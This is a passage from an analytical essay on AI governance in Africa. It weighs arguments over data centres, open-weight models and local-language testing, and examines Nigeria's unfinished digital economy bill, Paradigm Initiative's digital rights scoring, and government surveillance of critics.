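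A government could start smaller by refusing to buy any system whose seller doesn't publish separate results for the main local languages. A national standards body, such as the Nigerian one where Sesan chairs a committee, could write that requirement without waiting for the UN.

### Whether Africa should build more data centres

Many people who accept the argument want Africa to build its own AI capacity. ThisDay's *Africa Must Harness Data, ComputingPower to Develop AI, Says NITDA DG* (2025) reports that Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, the head of Nigeria's information technology agency, urged African countries to develop their own datasets and computing infrastructure. Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, has proposed a $10 billion fund for AI and related technology (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). The African Observatory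 on Responsible AI wants a global fund for computing power.

The Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* argues for caution, first because about 600 million Africans still lack electricity. Data centres run day and night, strain weak grids, create few permanent jobs and often use a lot of water for cooling. Their chips need replacing every few years, so a government that borrowed to buy them could still be repaying the loan when they were out of date.

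A data centre in Africa may also remain under foreign control. American law applies to servers that American companies run abroad, and Chinese law can compel Chinese companies to help their government's intelligence services. The Institute for Security Studies therefore takes seriously the suggestion that strict contracts, encryption and purchasing rules would protect Africans better than expensive new data centres. It does not oppose them altogether, but wants governments to fit them to needs such as health care and electricity.

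These are good reasons to doubt a $10 billion building programme and to consider a different remedy. They don't refute the argument, because they don't show that Africans have enough compute or that companies test systems properly in African languages.

Renting GPUs abroad is one alternative. Manouan and colleagues cite typical delays of 74 to 84 milliseconds between African users and the big cloud companies' servers, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. The longer delay can matter in a live spoken conversation, but it hardly affects training a model.

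Tsado and Lee argue that owning GPUs is far cheaper than renting them. They estimate that $1 million would give ten start-ups five hours a day each on a rented Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, for two years, at about $28 an hour. The same money spent on machines in Africa would give fifteen start-ups ten hours a day each for five years, at less than $4 an hour. But some cloud companies were renting out single A100s for less than $5 an hour in 2024, so the saving may be small. Tsado also has an interest in the question, having co-founded Alliance4ai, which helped to set up a GPU centre in Lagos, according to TechCabal's *The next decade of Africa's tech evolution*.

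Another option is to use AI systems that need less compute. African Business' *Strengthening Africa’s AI Foundations* (2025) describes a World Bank report that favours small AI systems designed for local needs. Some of these can run on a cheap phone. GSMA cites Fastagger, a Kenyan company that develops models for low-cost handsets with poor connections. Small systems suit narrow tasks such as spotting crop disease, but they don't replace the large general models that Africans also use.

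### What Africans already build

In his lecture *Flows Before Borders*, Gagliardone (2026) objects to describing Africa mainly by what it lacks. He points to researchers associated with Masakhane, a network that works on African languages. Some of them train one model on a family of languages, such as the Nguni group, which includes Zulu and Xhosa. These languages share vocabulary and grammar, so text in one helps the model with the others. Such a model also suits people who switch between languages as they talk.

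Gagliardone contrasts this with Europe, where he says each country pursues its own model. He overstates the contrast, because the large commercial models are also trained on many languages together. He gives no test results for the family-based models, and he accepts that most African languages lack enough text for the usual methods.

Gagliardone also questions whether owning data would help much. In 2021 a draft South African policy declared that data generated in the country would be its property, but the final version, in 2024, praised the free flow of data across borders. He thinks corporate lobbying may explain the change, but he considers the original aim mistaken, because data has little value to a country that can't use it. He would rather African countries pooled selected data on subjects such as health, farming and language.

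The lecture shows that not all AI is built elsewhere and identifies people who could help fix the problem, but it does not show that the shortages are unimportant. African researchers could also do some of the testing that foreign companies neglect. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* records that the director of Masakhane's language hub spoke at the launch of a Global South research network on AI safety.

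### Whether free models solve the problem

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download, run and modify. The Institute for Security Studies notes that African developers could adapt free American or Chinese models to local needs. This would save them the huge cost of training a large model from scratch. They would still have to pay to run the adapted model, and Manouan and colleagues point out that some techniques for running models efficiently don't work, or work slowly, on the older GPUs in many African supercomputers.

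Open-weight models also make independent testing easier. A researcher in Ibadan can test one in Yoruba without asking the developer, which meets part of the audit panel's demand for access. Most developers still keep their training data private, so the researcher may find a fault but be unable to trace its cause.

People who download a model have no say in how its developer designed it, and they can't make the developer release the next version. The developer has already chosen the training text and the way the model breaks words into pieces, both of which affect how well it handles a language. Users can train the model further on local text, but Gagliardone warns that this does not remove its underlying biases.

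Free models could still remove much of the basis for the argument, and not just change the remedy, if they worked well enough. If independent tests found them as accurate in Hausa, Amharic and Zulu as in English, the claim that AI serves speakers of those languages worse would be much weaker, although the complaints about mining and low pay would remain. If the tests found a large gap even after further training on local text, Africans would have a strong reason to demand a part in designing the models as well as access to them.

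## Rights-based AI rules within African countries

### What Sesan asked for in Abuja

International agreements leave most decisions about AI to national governments, and one of Sesan's few recorded statements on AI is about his own government. He made it in Abuja at a meeting on Nigeria's AI strategy and on a bill covering the digital economy and online government services. The meeting was on a Thursday, according to Yunusa in the Nigerian newspaper Peoples Daily, and probably on 11 July 2024, because Leadership's *AI*, a report published the day after the meeting, ran next to one on governors' reactions to a Supreme Court ruling of that date.

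Sesan urged government, companies and civil society to work together so that Nigeria would be "not merely discussing AI but actively using it to improve the economy". He complained that the country had set up a centre for AI and robotics years earlier but had not realised its potential. According to both newspapers, he also called for open policy debate, which he considered urgent while the authorities were treating protesters as criminals and arresting them unfairly.

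Sesan wants Nigerians to adopt AI and to be free to criticise the government while it decides how they should do so. Neither newspaper reports him proposing particular rules, and no statement of his can be found on what powers an AI regulator should have. Paradigm Initiative's publications go into more detail.

### What a rights-based approach requires

A rights-based approach bases the requirements for AI systems on duties that governments already have, such as protecting privacy and treating people equally. Paradigm Initiative recommended this approach to Côte d'Ivoire in a 2025 policy brief. It also urged the country to build the African Union's Continental AI Strategy into its own plans and to develop practical tools for carrying them out. The strategy treats human rights as a key part of AI governance, but it does not bind member states.

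The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors whether states follow the continent's human rights charter, has also drafted a study of AI and robotics. Paradigm Initiative commented on the draft in 2024 as part of a regional group of experts. In a March 2025 resolution, the Commission called on technology companies to transparently assess their effects on human rights, especially around elections, health crises and violent conflict.

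Rwanda shows what the approach would change in practice. In May 2025 its government approved a policy for sharing data between public bodies. Louis Gitinywa, who wrote the Rwanda chapter of Paradigm Initiative's *LONDA 2025 Digital Rights and Inclusion in Africa Report* (2026), objects that the policy:

- gives people no clear way to find out which agencies have shared their data, and does not clearly require agencies to tell them;
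- offers them little or no means of correcting or deleting it;
- sets no clear limit on how long agencies may keep it;
- lacks strong independent oversight.

Paradigm Initiative also wants governments to consult the public before they finalize such policies, and has pressed Zimbabwe to do so on AI. Kenya, Zimbabwe and Zambia drew up AI strategies in 2025 and faced complaints that they had involved too few of the people affected.

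Remedies for automated decisions are hard to provide. Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. The law allows exceptions, but if a lender's software refuses someone a loan under one of them, the applicant can still ask for a person to intervene, and can present their case and contest the decision. For this to work, the applicant has to know that software made the decision. The reviewer needs enough information to judge it and the authority to reverse it, and a regulator must be willing to act if the lender refuses a review.

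Many organisations in Nigeria seem to ignore the requirement for a real human decision, according to the data protection regulator's annual report for 2024, which Glory Chidera Madueke quotes in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026). The regulator called the practice "quite notorious in credit scoring" and strongly suspected that many people had been refused benefits without learning the true reason. The regulator is well placed to know, but it reported a suspicion about these refusals rather than a count of cases.

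### Nigeria's strategy and its unfinished bill

Nigeria had no national AI strategy when Paradigm Initiative made its 2021 map of AI in the country. Nigeria published one in 2024. Adaramola writes in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* that the strategy proposes national AI principles, a framework for managing risk and a regulatory body. Nigeria still has no binding law specifically on AI, as allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026) points out.

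Members of parliament have introduced several AI bills since 2021. The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which the Abuja meeting discussed, has advanced furthest. It would require AI systems to be fair, transparent, secure, non-discriminatory and open to human oversight, with heavier duties for systems that could do more harm. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) would enforce it and could inspect companies, accredit AI auditors, order corrections and suspend a system that posed an imminent risk.

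These powers match much of what Paradigm Initiative asks for, but the choice of regulator is a weakness. Madueke notes that the national strategy called for an independent body. NITDA is part of the government, promotes AI and plans to use it. In its roadmap, it considers having AI write first drafts of regulations. NITDA may be reluctant to suspend a system that another part of the government has bought.

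The bill's progress is also a reason to be cautious about official promises. It reached the Senate in July 2024. In November 2025 the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, expected the president to sign it by the end of the month, according to allAfrica's *Tinubu Will Sign Landmark Digital Bill Into Law This Month* (2025). Biometric Update's *Nigerian Deputy Speaker touts DPI bill as ‘historic opportunity’* reported after a March 2026 meeting that the bill had completed only its first reading in the House of Representatives. In July 2026 the chair of the Senate's technology committee said that the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). No report that it has become law can be found.

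### How Paradigm Initiative scores governments

Sesan is chief editor of Londa, Paradigm Initiative's annual report on digital rights. The 2025 edition covers 29 countries. Researchers, most of them named, write a chapter on each country from fieldwork and documents. The organisation gives each government a total score out of 60, based on 12 indicators such as internet shutdowns, data protection and arrests of journalists. The indicators draw on a declaration by the African Commission.

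Only one of the 12 indicators concerns AI, and it measures whether a country has national strategies for AI and other new technologies. According to the 2025 edition, 17 African countries have AI strategies. Paradigm Initiative's web page on its AI work gives slightly different figures, about 16 countries with strategies and 27 assessed.

An AI strategy is weak evidence that a government protects people. Onunwa and Shehu (2025) examined 20 countries in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* and found that more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had added budgets, laws or ways of monitoring progress. At the forum where Paradigm Initiative launched Londa 2025, Sesan warned that "we too often assume progress without truly measuring it". He was talking about digital inclusion in general, but the warning also applies to counting AI strategies.

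The overall scores also need to be read with care. According to Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026), Egypt rose from 32 to 38 in a year when it launched a second AI strategy and adopted an open data policy, although its laws still permit indefinite surveillance without clear safeguards. *Nigeria Drops in Africa's Digital Rights Score Index as South Africa Leads* (Okonji, 2026) reports that Rwanda came eighth, but the country's intelligence service has unlimited access to all communications there, according to Gitinywa's chapter. Nigeria fell five places while losing a single point, which means that many countries must have almost the same score, so the exact ranking means little and the chapters are more useful.

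### Governments that watch their critics

*The State of Deployment of Surveillance Technologies in Africa*, a 2024 Paradigm Initiative study, complicates the call for inclusion. Laibuta, Hove and colleagues (2024) conclude that state surveillance is pervasive across the continent and that governments often justify it by citing national security. They collected cases from Central, East, Southern and West Africa, identified the agencies and suppliers involved and examined the privacy laws, working largely from press reports, legislation and earlier research.

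Their Nigerian cases include four southern state governors who bought hacking tools as security equipment and used them against political opponents. In 2021 the communications minister gave security agencies access to the national identity and SIM card databases, then did not answer a freedom of information request about the safeguards. Lagos announced 13,000 street cameras in 2016 and another 10,000 in 2018.

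The study's spending figures are less reliable. Its figure of $9 billion for Nigeria's 2020 surveillance budget was probably in naira, since $9 billion would have been more than a quarter of the federal budget. Its figure of at least 127 billion naira spent on surveillance and security systems between 2014 and 2017 is more plausible.

Most of the abuses that Laibuta and colleagues describe involve phone tapping, spyware and searches of seized devices, not AI. The evidence that African governments spy on their critics is much stronger than the evidence that they have used AI to do so. But Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that 11 African governments have spent at least $2 billion on Chinese surveillance systems, including AI-enabled cameras. With facial recognition software, police can search recordings from thousands of cameras for one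 face, far more cameras than they could watch themselves.

CIPESA's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* says that none of the 11 countries has laws that can balance security against human rights. It also says that activists and journalists are less willing to join protests when they know the state can identify them. This harm can occur even if the police never use the recordings. It bears on Sesan's point in Abuja because people who are afraid to protest have less influence over policy, including AI policy.

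A government can therefore represent Africa internationally and still silence its own people. Rwanda hosted the meeting that produced the Africa Declaration on AI. Zambia has an AI strategy and came sixth in Londa 2025. But in early 2026, its government forced the organisers of RightsCon, a large international digital rights conference, to cancel the event less than a week before it was due to start in Zambia.

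African governments should still be included in international talks, since American, European and Chinese companies sell many of these systems and the rules for exporting them need African agreement too. But counting African delegations is a poor way to judge whether Africans' interests are represented, because a delegation could sincerely demand a fairer share of the world's computing power and still oppose any limit on facial recognition. This strengthens the argument for giving civil society a separate voice.

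### Whether early rules would slow local firms

Some people worry that African countries will regulate AI before they have an AI industry. Large foreign companies already employ lawyers and compliance staff, while a start-up in Lagos may have neither, so the same rule can cost the start-up far more relative to its income.

Adaramola writes that penalties under the Nigerian bill could include fines of up to 10 million naira (about $7,300) or up to 2% of a company's yearly revenue in Nigeria, depending on how serious the breach is. A percentage is fairer to small companies and more likely to deter large ones. For a start-up earning 50 million naira a year, the fixed maximum would be a fifth of its revenue, while 2% would be only 1 million naira. For a bank earning 500 billion naira, the fixed maximum would be trivial, but 2% would be 10 billion naira.

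The bill also provides for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could test new products under supervision, with agreed safeguards. At the meeting where Sesan spoke, Precious Nwadike, an analyst at the consultancy Tech Hive Advisory, suggested a transition period of six months to a year before the law took effect. She also wanted companies to bear the main penalty for breaches, with their officers liable only for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Such measures would reduce the burden on new companies without removing anyone's rights.

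Egypt's AI strategies suggest that a government can pursue growth and rights together, at least in its stated policy. The first, from 2021, concentrated on development. In the second, which runs to 2030, the government also commits to AI that respects human rights, protects privacy and promotes social justice. But these commitments cost companies little until Egypt turns them into enforceable rules, so they are not evidence of how such rules would affect investment.

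Rwanda, which has had a data protection law modelled on the European Union's since 2021, could provide better evidence. Economists could compare the number of technology companies founded there and the funding they raised, before and after the law, with the same figures in similar countries without such a law. Until somebody does this, claims that rights slow growth, or encourage it by building trust, are largely guesses.

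A separate Nigerian proposal, the Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill, is more open to the objection. It would make foreign digital companies store Nigerians' data in the country and pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into an AI fund if they train models on that data. The bill could raise prices for local companies that rely on foreign cloud services. It might not help privacy either, because Nigerian security agencies would find it easier to demand data stored in Nigeria.

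### Whether written rights matter where regulators are weak

The sceptics have better support for their other argument, that a right is worth little if the regulator lacks the money, skill or independence to enforce it. Nigerian credit scoring is one example. Rwanda's data protection office has published guidance since it opened in 2022, but Gitinywa could find no public record of any enforcement action by it. Rwanda's data protection law also contains exemptions for national security, where people may need protection most. In Kenya, the messaging service Telegram went down in 2025 despite court orders against blocking it.

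Supporters of a rights-based approach can reply that written rights give people grounds to sue. In 2025 the Federal High Court in Abuja ruled that Domino's Pizza had breached the constitution and the Data Protection Act by using a customer's data for marketing. Paradigm Initiative counts the judgment as one of its own victories. Public pressure can also work. Johannesburg repealed a by-law on private security cameras after civil society groups objected that it threatened privacy.

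These successes were against a restaurant chain and a city council, which have much less power to resist than an intelligence service. Senegal is a harder test. The court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS condemned the state for shutting down the internet in 2023, and the government kept the internet on throughout 2025. Global Voices credits the judgment, but Senegal also elected a new president in 2024, and the new government may have kept the internet on without it.

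Countries with weak regulators have reason to choose rules that are easier to enforce. A law that grades every AI system by risk requires specialists, and NITDA would have to compete with private companies to hire them. Journalists and courts can more easily enforce a ban on facial recognition at protests, or a duty to publish every contract for surveillance equipment. CIPESA recommends judicial oversight, open purchasing, and restrictions on facial recognition.

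Madueke wants the state to use its power as a customer to insist on contracts that let officials inspect the AI systems they buy and trace the cause of errors. She adds that this requires public employees who can test the systems themselves. This approach also works only if the government wants to know what went wrong, and it may not want to if it uses the system to watch its opponents.
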